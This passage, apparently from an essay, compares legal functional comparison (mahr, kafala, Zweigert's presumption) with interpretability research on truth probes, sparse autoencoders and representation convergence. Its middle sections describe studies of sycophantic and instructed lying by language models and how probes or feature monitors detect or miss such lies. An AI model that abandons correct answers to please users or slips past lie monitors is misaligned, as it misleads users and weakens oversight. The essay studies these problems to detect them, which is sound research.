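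The German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) settled on a category for the mahr in BGH (2009). The couple were Iranian citizens when they married in Tehran in 1992, and the husband promised a mahr of a Koran, a mirror, a pair of candlesticks and 15 million rials. They left Iran the next year, later became German citizens and divorced in Germany in 2006. By then, the 15 million rials were worth only €1,428.23. Iranian law adjusts a mahr for inflation, which would have raised the sum to €13,204.60.

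The court considered each likely category and explained why it did not fit:

- *Maintenance* depends on need. A mahr does not, and a husband may owe both.
- *Matrimonial property* in German law shares out what the spouses gain during the marriage. The couple agree on a mahr without regard to later gains, and it may be purely symbolic.
- *Contract* overlooks that the promise belongs to marriage law, even though it usually rests on an agreement.
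- *Divorce or inheritance*, depending on when the wife claims, would give one promise two classifications. Her right arises at the wedding and does not change its character later.

The court classified the mahr under "general effects of marriage", a residual category for whatever the more specific rules do not cover. Since both spouses were now German, German law applied, and the wife received the unadjusted €1,428.23. If the court had classified the mahr as matrimonial property, the law that applied when they married, which was Iranian, would have governed, and she would have received about nine times as much. Wurmnest (2007), in *The Tale of the mahr*, had argued for the provision that best captures the scope and function of the mahr. But a functional test gives no clear answer when the functions fit different provisions.

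Some cases provide no evidence about which category fits best, because the result is the same under every category considered. *What is a Mahr?* (2020), on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law, discusses a later case about a husband who had promised his wife a pilgrimage to Mecca. The BGH considered four alternatives to its usual category, and all of them led to German law because the couple lived in Germany. The wife lost because no notary had recorded the promise. German law requires notarial recording for promises of gifts, and the court extended that requirement to the mahr. In another German decision, reported in the collection IPRspr, every category that the court considered led to Afghan law.

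The match can also change while the institution stays the same. The BGH's *Wirksamkeit einer aus dem islamischen Rechtskreis stammenden Brautgabevereinbarung* (2026) concerned an Iranian husband who had promised his wife 814 gold coins as mahr. The court held that a typical mahr counts as matrimonial property under a European Union regulation, whose rules on applicable law cover couples who married on or after 29 January 2019. For couples who married earlier, a mahr remains a general effect of marriage under the old German rules.

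The BGH traced this difference to two methods of characterisation. Under the German rules, a judge identifies the purpose of the foreign institution, compares it functionally with German institutions and then places it in a category based on German concepts. Under the European regulation, the judge can look only at the purpose of the rule that selects the applicable law, because the Union has no marriage law of its own from which to take the concepts. The European category of matrimonial property is also much broader than the German one and covers nearly all the financial consequences of marriage.

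The couple had married in 2010, so the old rules applied, and these made German law applicable because the couple had become refugees in Germany. But the Refugee Convention protects rights that refugees have already acquired. The wife therefore kept her claim under Iranian law, and the court upheld an award of €293,230.40. It also abandoned any suggestion in its 2009 decision that a later change of applicable law affects what the husband owes.

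Hook suggests classifying the particular issue rather than the institution as a whole. Whether a mahr replaces a wife's share of the couple's property is a question for property law, and whether it excludes maintenance is a question for maintenance law. If a wife simply wants her husband to keep his promise, Hook thinks contract fits best on balance.

New Zealand's Court of Appeal later treated a claim of this last kind as contractual, according to the University of Otago's *The Court of Appeal on the enforceability of the nikah* (2024). The couple had married in Dubai but planned to live in New Zealand, and the court applied New Zealand law. Under the law of the United Arab Emirates, the reason for the divorce would not have affected the wife's claim. Under New Zealand law, whether it did depended on how to interpret the marriage contract in the light of general principles of Sharia. The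 court did not have enough evidence about those principles, so it sent the case back.

A forced choice can harm the people involved. Scheunchen argues that inconsistent rulings in the United States harm women in particular, because they usually give up either the mahr or other claims they might have had under state property rules. Courts accept such harm because they need to know which law to apply. Interpretability researchers seldom face that constraint, so they can follow Hook's approach and record a separate match for each function, even if several internal categories together serve the functions of one concept.

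### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Truth is a good test case because people use the concept for many purposes. They call it true that Paris is in France, that a triangle has three sides and that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a language model has one direction for all such statements or a separate direction for each kind. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both kinds of direction exist, along with others that cover some domains but not all.

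They built a data set with five types of truth:

- *Definitional*: "A triangle has three sides".
- *Empirical*: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level".
- *Logical*: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C".
- *Fictional*: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".
- *Ethical*: whether people generally recognise a described action as right or wrong.

Each type had about 1,200 statements, half of them true, except for the ethical type, which had 4,000 examples from an existing data set. A language model wrote the other statements, and Ying and colleagues removed poor ones by hand.

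They also built two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding an introduction from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a certain answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, and as honest if it kept that answer.

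For *expectation-inverted lying*, the model was instructed to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expected false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled the true ones as lies. People may reasonably dispute this label, because an actor who departs from a script by telling the truth is not obviously lying. But labelling the statements this way separates their literal truth from whether the model does what the user expects.

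The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model released in 2024. Ying and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations at layer 33, averaged over the words of each statement or answer. Within a single domain, the probes were nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.95. They transferred well between the five types of truth; for example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

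On both sets of lies, however, probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing. This is odd for the expectation-inverted set, because its labels were reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, while one that tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected should have scored near 1. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it had at least partly learned literal truth with the opposite sign.

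### What joint training recovered

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It performed well on every domain, about as well as the best probes trained on individual domains. The activations therefore contained a direction that worked everywhere, but training on a single domain had not found it. A probe that fails to transfer is too narrow, but the model may still have a broader category.

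Although joint training succeeds, the general direction cannot be tracking literal truth alone. It has to rank false statements as more honest than true ones in the expectation-inverted set, and do the reverse in the empirical set. It may track something closer to "what an honest answer would be in this context", or combine several distinctions that together fit the labels.

On the sycophancy set, a probe could also separate lies from honest answers by detecting only that the user disagrees with the model, not that the model has switched to the user's answer. In Ying and colleagues' example of a lie, the user proposes an answer that differs from the model's original one, while in their honest example the user proposes the same answer. Neither example covers the case where the user disagrees and the model keeps its original answer. A probe for lying should give that case a low score, and a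 probe for disagreement should give it a high one.

### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

To explain why some probes transferred and others did not, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions using the usual measure, the cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine predicted transfer only moderately well, accounting for 56% of the variation (*R*² = 0.56). Even probes that transferred almost perfectly often looked unrelated by this measure.

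The reason is that activations do not vary equally in all directions. At this layer they have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions without this affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used the *Mahalanobis cosine*, which weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

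cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_AᵀΣ*w*_B / (√(*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_A) √(*w*_BᵀΣ*w*_B))

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

For example, suppose two independent dimensions have variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look almost opposed. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes give similar scores to most inputs because they give the same weight to the dimension in which the inputs vary most.

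The new measure predicted transfer with an *R*² of 0.98. This close fit is less surprising because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is almost perfect on a domain, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do well there. The measure also requires a probe for each domain, so researchers cannot use it to predict transfer to a kind of lying for which they have no examples. Its value is in correcting the mistaken inference that nearly perpendicular probes show that a model has separate categories for two kinds of truth.

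### General and specific directions

Joint training finds a direction that works across domains, but it doesn't show whether the model also has directions for only one domain. To find those, Ying and colleagues removed information from the activations in stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, so that no probe can use it again.
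3. Repeat this to obtain several general directions, each perpendicular to the others.
4. Do the same for groups of domains that still share information.
5. Train a probe on one domain at a time, using what is left.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model lied about insider trading. The directions left at the end were each still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

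In another experiment, Ying and colleagues found directions that represent truth in several domains but not all. They removed everything a linear probe could use to recognise truth in one domain, then retrained probes on the others. Each retrained probe remained perfect on its own domain and transferred to some other domains, but failed completely on the rest. In a mathematical model of the results, directions shared by three to six domains had the largest role. Truth in this network therefore resembles the trust, whose functions German law divides among several categories, except that the network's categories overlap more.

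Ying and colleagues next tested whether the model uses these directions. They switched to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asked it 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as the name of another person. They added a direction to the model's computations at layer 15 and measured the change in

log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(wrong answer)

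The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The directions that raised it made the wrong answer less likely but left the probability of the correct answer unchanged. Both effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and there was hardly any effect when it initially preferred the wrong one. The interventions shifted the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers.

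One explanation is that the general direction is a combination of specific ones, which a probe can use to detect lies even though the model never uses the combination itself. Another is the choice of test, which used factual questions, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general one did, so a test on sycophantic lies might rank the directions differently. So far, the general direction has been shown to help detect lies but not to make the model more truthful, and researchers should record these as separate functions.

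### How post-training, depth and wording affect the match

The boundaries between these categories can shift during training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which lack the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on four of the five types, all except the ethical one, reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, they reached only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Post-training had moved sycophantic lying further from the other kinds of falsehood.

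Ying and colleagues suggest this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The experiment shows the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. The result was also less robust in the Qwen models, where it appeared only when stronger regularisation kept the probes' weights smaller.

A match can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on the simplest statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", were almost perfect on statements of that form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes between layers 4 and 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one.

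A score near 0 requires as much information as a score near 1. The probe may have been tracking whether the city and the country belong together. If they do, a simple statement is true and a negated one is false. By the middle layers the reversal had disappeared, and the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation two directions explained at different layers. True and false statements swap sides along one direction when they contain "not", but keep their sides along the other. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues argue that earlier researchers, who studied layer 12 and concluded that models represent truth in two dimensions, had found a transitional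 stage.

The difficulty of the statement also affects the match. A probe trained on simple facts did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on the same task with two cities barely helped, giving an AUROC of 0.57 on the longer lists. A probe trained on the longer lists themselves reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained at least some of the information. However, the longer lists also made the sentences longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

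Even the wording of the request changes the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each simple fact, the probes trained with the question were almost perpendicular in many layers to those trained without it. This comparison used the ordinary cosine, which Ying and colleagues found misleading, but direct tests supported the result. In some layers, the accuracy of probes trained without the question dropped sharply when it was present. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly without the question, but with it they reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, negations and pairs of facts.

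Recording only that "this model has a truth direction" is therefore as incomplete as recording only that "German law has a trust". The record should also include the layer, the prompt, the types of statement and the model version. Both studies used models released in 2024, and newer models may divide the same functions differently among their internal categories.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

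Sparse autoencoders create a similar recording problem, though partly for different reasons. When researchers enlarge an autoencoder, a broad feature often divides into narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, a small autoencoder might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. The split is harmless if researchers notice it, because they can match the concept "mathematics" to the whole group.

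*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A feature seems to represent a general concept but stays inactive for some examples, because a more specific feature encodes the concept in those cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letters of words as their example. An autoencoder may have a feature that is active for words beginning with S but not for "snake", because the feature for "snake" also encodes its first letter.

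Absorption occurs because the training penalises active features. Suppose the activation for "snake" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, *u* for "begins with S" and *v* for the animal. The autoencoder could rebuild it with two features, each at strength 1:

*h* = 1·*u* + 1·*v*, with a penalty of 2λ

Or it could learn a single "snake" feature that already includes the first letter:

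*h* = √2·((*u* + *v*)/√2), with a penalty of about 1.41λ

Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the one with a single feature gives a lower training loss. Training therefore favors switching off the autoencoder's S feature for "snake", even if the language model itself uses *u* for every word that begins with S. This gap in the S feature comes from the autoencoder and need not exist in the language model.

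Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models, and changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder did not solve it. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included absorption among eight tests of more than 200 autoencoders. Its severity depended on the design, and the Matryoshka autoencoder did much better than most. This type trains nested groups of features so that the smallest group must rebuild the activation on its own, which protects general features. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) reported that penalising features that point in similar directions reduced absorption by 65%.

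These tests mostly concern the first letters of words, which researchers can check for every word. They do not show how often absorption affects a concept such as truth. Ying and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues used probes, so their results cannot show this either. If absorption does affect such concepts, a feature for false statements might fail to activate on false medical claims because a feature for medical misinformation had absorbed them. Someone who monitored only the general feature would miss those claims.

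There may be no single correct level of detail for a model's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025) trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that larger autoencoders contained some features that smaller ones had missed. Autoencoders of different sizes can therefore divide the same activations differently, so the record of a match should include the autoencoder the feature came from.

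A probe can help find the gaps. Researchers can train one on the whole concept and look for inputs it classifies correctly while the general feature is inactive. They can then check which other features are active on those inputs and point partly in the probe's direction.

### A match table for truth

The results for truth can go into a table with one row for each function and one column for each candidate. The columns for single-type probes, the general direction and the specific directions come from Ying and colleagues, and the last column comes from Poulis and colleagues. The steering results are for Llama 3.1 8B, while Ying and colleagues' detection results are for Llama 3.3 70B. "Not tested" is a separate entry from "no", so that a missing test does not look like a failed match.

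| Function | Probe for one of the five truth types | General direction from joint training | Domain-specific directions | Probe for simple facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate true from false statements | Yes, and it transfers well between the five types | Yes | Only in their own domain | Yes, from layer 4 |
| Detect sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | No, AUROC about 0.55 | Yes, if the training includes such lies | Only in their own domain | Not tested |
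| Classify negated statements correctly | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Reversed in layers 4–10, correct from the middle layers |
| Check a count over five cities | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Much weaker than on simple facts |
| Widen the gap in probability between correct and wrong factual answers | Not tested | No, −0.07 | Mostly yes, +0.05 on average | Not tested |

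## Deciding what it means when no counterpart is found

When a comparatist finds no counterpart, the foreign system may lack the institution, or the comparatist may have asked the wrong question or looked in the wrong place. Comparative lawyers' rule for this situation has become the most disputed part of the functional method.

### Zweigert's presumption of similarity

Konrad Zweigert told comparatists to assume that different societies face similar needs and that every society must have institutions that meet those needs in order to survive. Someone who finds no functional equivalent should therefore doubt the search before concluding that none exists. Michaels quotes Zweigert's advice to check whether the original question was "purely functional" and whether the comparatist had spread the net "quite wide enough".

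Searching English law for the German principle of good faith would fail the first check, and searching only New Zealand's court reports for accident compensation would fail the second.

In the fuller passage that Brand quotes, the comparatist "can rest content" if the systems reach similar results, but must go back and check if the results differ greatly. The comparatist will therefore recheck a mistaken finding of difference but not a mistaken finding of similarity.

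### Three criticisms

Michaels suggests that Zweigert's rule may have attracted more criticism than any other statement in the history of comparative law, and discusses three objections to it. One concerns scientific method. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses, but Zweigert's rule requires comparatists to keep working until they confirm theirs. They will nearly always succeed if they can reword the question as often as they like.

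Critics also object that the rule favours sameness. Some want comparatists to be neutral, and others want them to favour difference. In *The Same as the Different*, Legrand (2022) rejects the assumption that laws have things in common and argues that comparison must address difference, "for this is all there is". Legrand's *The same and the different* opens with a remark by G. K. Chesterton about two ceremonies, one in which a sword taps a man's shoulder and one in which it cuts off his head. An observer might class the two together, but they are not at all similar for the man.

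The remaining objection is that institutions look similar only after the comparatist has stripped away their context. Stephenson (2025), in *‘Difference’ and ‘Similarity’ in Comparative Law*, quotes the main critics. Günter Frankenberg accuses functionalists of treating function as a "principle of reality" when it is only a device for ordering the world. He thinks they are unlikely to "recognize or respect, let alone relish" differences. Pierre Legrand calls functionalism "a vast equivalency-producing machine".

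Frankenberg and Legrand draw different lessons from this. Frankenberg recommends *distancing*, or trying to break away from one's settled beliefs, and *differencing*, or admitting that one always observes from a particular position. He also wants "thick" comparison that restores the law's detail. Legrand thinks Frankenberg does not go far enough because, in his view, nobody can truly understand another legal system. A researcher can follow Frankenberg's advice by recording more about each institution. If Legrand is right, no evidence could count for or against a match, so looking for one would have little point.

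### Michaels's reply

Michaels defends the presumption of similarity partly by its history. Zweigert wrote after a war fought on claims of insurmountable differences between peoples, when ordinary lawyers assumed that foreign law was different. Replacing his presumption with a presumption of difference would only make difference the rule and similarity the exception.

Michaels's main reply is that critics have misunderstood what the presumption covers. The presumption is that if a society has problem *a*, it must have some institution that responds to *a*, and that all such institutions are functionally equivalent. It is not a claim that institutions are alike, or even that societies have the same problems.

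This defence makes the presumption much weaker. Michaels admits that it is close to a tautology, because functionalists compare only institutions that serve the same function, and such institutions are by definition similar in that respect. Michaels still thinks the presumption is useful because it helps a comparatist make sense of one legal system in relation to another.

But only half of the presumption is true by definition. Two institutions that solve the same problem are equivalent as solutions to it, but a society can have the problem without solving it. A country can leave accident victims without compensation for generations, and a network can face a problem throughout training and never learn to handle it. The presumption is therefore reasonable for a network only when its behaviour suggests that it handles the problem.

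### Where the dispute stands

Stephenson describes comparative law as "stuck in an epistemic muddle", with supporters and opponents of functionalism both calling for reform. He finds the critics' case "imprecise and overstated". People can only process information by leaving out particulars, so leaving some out does not in itself make a comparison defective. The important question is how abstract the description should be for its purpose, and he argues that neither Frankenberg nor Legrand addresses this properly.

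Stephenson's own proposal draws on the process philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead and Alfred Korzybski, who saw things as temporarily stable patterns in a world of constant change. He finds similar ideas in Rabel's early work and wants comparatists to become skilled at constructing similarities as well as differences. He concedes that the critics have some legitimate worries, including that comparatists may deduce their results from first principles instead of observing foreign law. A comparatist who treats the presumption as a finding risks this mistake, and it is much safer to use it only as a reason to look again.

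### Kafala and adoption

The care of abandoned children shows how much the level of description matters. Adoption, which goes back to Roman law, makes a child the adopter's legal son or daughter. Islamic law prohibits this but provides *kafala*, a voluntary undertaking to support, educate and protect a child. Algeria's Family Code requires the guardian to do so "in the same manner as a father would care for his son", but the child keeps any known parentage.

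| Function | Adoption | Algerian kafala |
|---|---|---|
| Provide care and education | Yes | Yes |
| Give an adult authority to decide for the child | Yes | Yes |
| Create a legal parent–child relationship | Yes | No |
| Make the child the carer's heir without a will | Yes | No |
| Continue after the child comes of age | Yes | No |

In *Harroudj v. France* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether France had to treat kafala as equivalent to adoption. Katya Harroudj, a French citizen, had received an Algerian girl named Hind into kafala and brought her to France when Hind was three months old. French courts refused to let her adopt Hind because French law generally prohibits adopting a foreign child whose own national law forbids adoption.

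The court examined the law of 22 other European states and found that none regarded a foreign kafala as adoption. Where their courts recognised its effects, they treated it as a form of guardianship or as a placement with a view to adoption. France likewise gave Harroudj parental authority, and she could fill some of the remaining gaps, for example by making a will in Hind's favour. Hind could also apply for French nationality after five years in the care of a French citizen, which would make adoption possible. The judges unanimously found no violation of the right to respect for family life.

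In *SM v Entry Clearance Officer, UK Visa Section* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how European immigration law classifies kafala. A French couple living in Britain had become guardians of an Algerian girl under kafala, and British officials refused to admit her as an adopted child. The court held that she was not the couple's "direct descendant", a category that includes adopted children, because kafala creates no parent–child relationship. But she counted as an "other family member". Britain in principle had to let her in if she depended on her guardians and they would lead a genuine family life together.

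Whether kafala has a counterpart therefore depends on the purpose. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, found one for nationality claims in its *Arrêt du 21 janvier 2026*. French law lets a child claim nationality if a French citizen has raised the child for at least three years following a court decision. In this case, two Moroccan notaries had drawn up the kafala deed, and a French official refused to register the claim. The court held that the deed counted as a court decision because a Moroccan court had approved it after checking that it served the child's interests.

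Zweigert's advice to reword the question helps at first. A French lawyer who asks how Algeria gives abandoned children new legal parents will find nothing, but one who asks how Algeria provides for abandoned children will find kafala. The critics are right, though, that a lawyer who stopped there would overlook the fact that kafala doesn't give the child new legal parents, and inheritance and nationality can depend on parentage.

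The Algerian code expressly prohibits adoption, so no one has to infer its absence from a failed search. In a case about a Moroccan child, a Spanish court likewise noted that Moroccan law did not merely "disregard" adoption but banned it. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *El Majdoub Bakkali v. Spain* (2026), an appeal court in Barcelona then asked whether kafala had a compatible counterpart in Spanish law that did not imply full membership of the family. The Spanish courts settled on guardianship, or foster care with a guardian's powers. The European court saw no reason to object and declared the guardian's complaint inadmissible.

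Courts can also recognise a foreign arrangement without giving it a domestic counterpart. France forbids surrogacy and has no legal category for it. According to EAPIL's *French Supreme Court Rules Foreign Surrogacy Requires no Adaptation* (2024), French parents asked the courts to treat a foreign surrogacy as a full adoption, but the Cour de cassation ruled that recognising the surrogacy did not require adapting it to French categories. Service Public reports that in July 2026 the same court quashed a ruling that had given Canadian surrogacy orders the effects of an adoption.

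### Natural latents

Zweigert supported the presumption with a broad claim about what societies need to survive. Researchers have a more exact argument for expecting people and machines to share some categories. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains the connection between them with a *latent variable*, a quantity it does not observe directly. The two agents may use entirely different latent variables, so Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure of finding hers in Bob's.

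Alice's variable, Λ, must meet two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. They prove that Alice can calculate it from Bob's latent variable if his variable also satisfies mediation.

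Suppose a dealer takes either a red-backed or a blue-backed pack from a drawer, draws a card, returns it, shuffles and draws again. The back of each card shows the pack's colour, which satisfies redundancy. Once Alice knows the colour, she can learn nothing about the second card from the face of the first, which satisfies mediation. Bob might think instead about which of three shops sold the pack. Two of the shops sell only red packs and the third sells only blue. Bob's variable contains more detail than Alice's, but he can always work out the colour from the shop.

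The proof works because anything that both cards reveal is information they share, and all the information they share must pass through Bob's variable if it satisfies mediation. The two conditions are also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use either card as his latent variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each.

Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem allows for small errors. A single roll of a loaded die gives little information about how the die is loaded. If Alice and Bob have 1,000 rolls, the first 500 and the last 500 will give nearly the same estimate of the loading, so the loading is approximately a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is another example, because one can estimate it accurately from any sizeable part of the gas.

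Wentworth and Lorell also expect different systems to converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that each observation reveals, which should help a system that cannot rely on any single input. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

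The theorem has limits when applied to a human concept and a language model. The person and the model must agree in their predictions about the two observations, and a natural latent may not exist. The theorem also allows the calculation from Bob's variable to Alice's to be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter and colleagues showed how much an unrestricted map can compute by itself, so being able to recover the information from the model does not mean the model uses it.

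Truth may not qualify as a natural latent in text. Suppose two encyclopedias make the same false claim because both copied it from an older book. What the older book said explains why they agree, but the falsity of the claim does not. Across a large body of human writing, "what people usually say" may meet the mediation condition better than "what is true". The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a model trained on that writing has a category for truth, even though probes have found truth directions in particular models.

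### Do networks converge?

Experiments have given researchers another reason to presume similarity. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained separately, even on different kinds of data, increasingly represent the same underlying reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite it along with the success of merging separately trained networks. They also point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless the babies had already narrowed down what the word might refer to.

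Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, argue that claims of "concept alignment" have lumped together four different properties. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has broken down the activations of each of two image networks into features:

| | For each image | Only over the whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | An image's activation in one network can be turned into its activation in the other | The translated activations have the same overall distribution as the other network's |
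| Concept consistency | The image activates corresponding features in both networks | The features have the same overall distribution in both networks |

A match for each image guarantees a match over the whole collection, but the reverse isn't true. If two features are active equally often and in similar patterns, swapping their labels wouldn't change the overall statistics.

Dhimoila and colleagues tested this on three image networks. They trained autoencoders to rebuild the activations and, in some versions, to satisfy one or more of the four properties. Some versions used *paired* data, where the researchers knew which activations in the different networks came from the same image. They scored how well the translation worked and how well the features corresponded.

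| Additional training goal | Translation score | Concept consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation, paired data | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency, paired data | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both, paired data | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, matching overall distributions only | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Both, matching distributions plus 1 pair in 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.544 |
| Both, matching distributions plus 1 pair in 100 | 0.732 | 0.795 |

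These results only partly support the convergence hypothesis. The networks have enough in common for a few pairs to reveal detailed correspondences, but the overall statistics did not reveal them. Good translation also did not ensure that individual features matched. A person could agree with a network about which images are similar and still find that none of its features corresponded to a familiar concept.

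The results also show how misleading a failed search can be. The concept consistency score was 0.000 without pairs and 0.795 with one pair in a hundred, although the image networks were the same. Schlesinger's questionnaires served a similar purpose to the pairs, because putting the same facts to every legal system shows which rules correspond.

Translating activations into the other network's terms and back is a plausible test, but it can miss the problem. A translator who confuses two words in one direction and makes the opposite mistake on the way back will still recover the original text. Dhimoila and colleagues trained one version to minimize the loss on this round trip, and it scored only 0.072 on translation and 0.000 on concept consistency.

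Searches can also err towards similarity. A *crosscoder* is a type of autoencoder that adds together several networks' outputs to produce one shared list of features. Its concept consistency score was 0.794 with the shared list, but 0.000 when Dhimoila and colleagues looked at each network's contribution separately. The high score came from the way the crosscoder combines the networks. One would expect this from Legrand's phrase about an equivalency-producing machine.

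Training with pairs might also create some false correspondences. To check, Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature and asked which of two other sets belonged to its counterpart in another network. The odds of a correct answer were 2.75 times as high for well-matched features as for features from autoencoders trained without a matching goal. In a separate test with artificial data, training with a translation goal revealed what the sources shared without erasing what was unique to each. But they acknowledge that their framework concentrates on shared structure and does not explicitly model what belongs to only one network.

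### Similarity from common descent

Similar institutions can come from a common source. French and German law both include adoption, but both also draw on Roman law. That they share it is weaker evidence that abandoned children everywhere need new legal parents than if each country had developed adoption independently. Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*, after Francis Galton, who in the 1880s asked how many of the customs in a comparison of societies had been borrowed.

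Kafala helps to separate the two explanations because it provides for the care of abandoned children in a tradition that rejected adoption. Care therefore looks more like a response to a shared problem than parentage does. The evidence is not fully independent, since people who wrote a code banning adoption already knew about adoption.

Language models have a much closer connection to human concepts because they learn from human writing. A model may have a category for deception because it needs to keep track of its own false statements, or because novels and court reports often describe lying. In a test that used stories, the category would look much the same either way. Agreement between two language models adds little evidence if they learned from largely the same text. Image networks are a somewhat better comparison, but people took the photographs and often wrote the captions or labels.

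A category that a model learned from human writing can still be a real match for the human one. If the model uses a category taken from fiction to recognise lies in the conversations it reads, the category is no less useful for that purpose because of its origin. But that origin weakens the inference that a model with our category also has the problem we use it to solve. Testing whether the model registers its own deception requires cases in which the model itself misleads someone, because a category learned from stories may be active only when the model reads about liars.

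Othello-GPT is unusual because it was trained only on lists of moves, so its categories cannot have come from descriptions. Researchers could try something similar with a language model by removing every passage that discusses a concept from the training text and checking whether the model still develops a corresponding category. This would be difficult for a concept as common as truth, which people rely on even when they do not mention it.

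### When to accept that a counterpart is absent

How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a counterpart exists, and let *s* be the probability that the search would find it if it did. If the search never reports a counterpart that is not there, then

*P*(exists | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

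Zweigert's presumption corresponds to a high *p*, and his advice to check the question and widen the net is a way to raise *s*. The invented figures below compare a supporter of the presumption with a neutral researcher:

| Starting assumption | Weak search, *s* = 0.5 | Strong search, *s* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter, *p* = 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Neutral, *p* = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

After a weak search, the supporter still thinks a counterpart probably exists, while the neutral researcher doubts it. After a strong search, both think it is probably absent. This answers much of the objection about scientific method, as long as the supporter estimates *s* and does not raise *p* after every failed search.

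Researchers should accept that a network lacks a counterpart only under certain conditions:

1. *The statement of the problem is sound.* It should not contain a human label that the network has no reason to follow, as "black" and "white" did for Othello.
2. *The search works on a known case.* The same tools, with the same amount of data, should find a comparable category in a network that is known to have it. The search without pairs would have failed this test.
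3. *The search covers the likely hiding places.* These include other layers, groups of features and directions that emerge only from joint training, like the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found.
4. *The network's behaviour is consistent with absence.* If it reliably handles new cases that seem to require the concept, something inside it is doing the work, and the search should continue for a functional equivalent.
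5. *The absence predicts something.* It should imply particular mistakes, or follow from something about the training, and researchers should write down the prediction before they test it.

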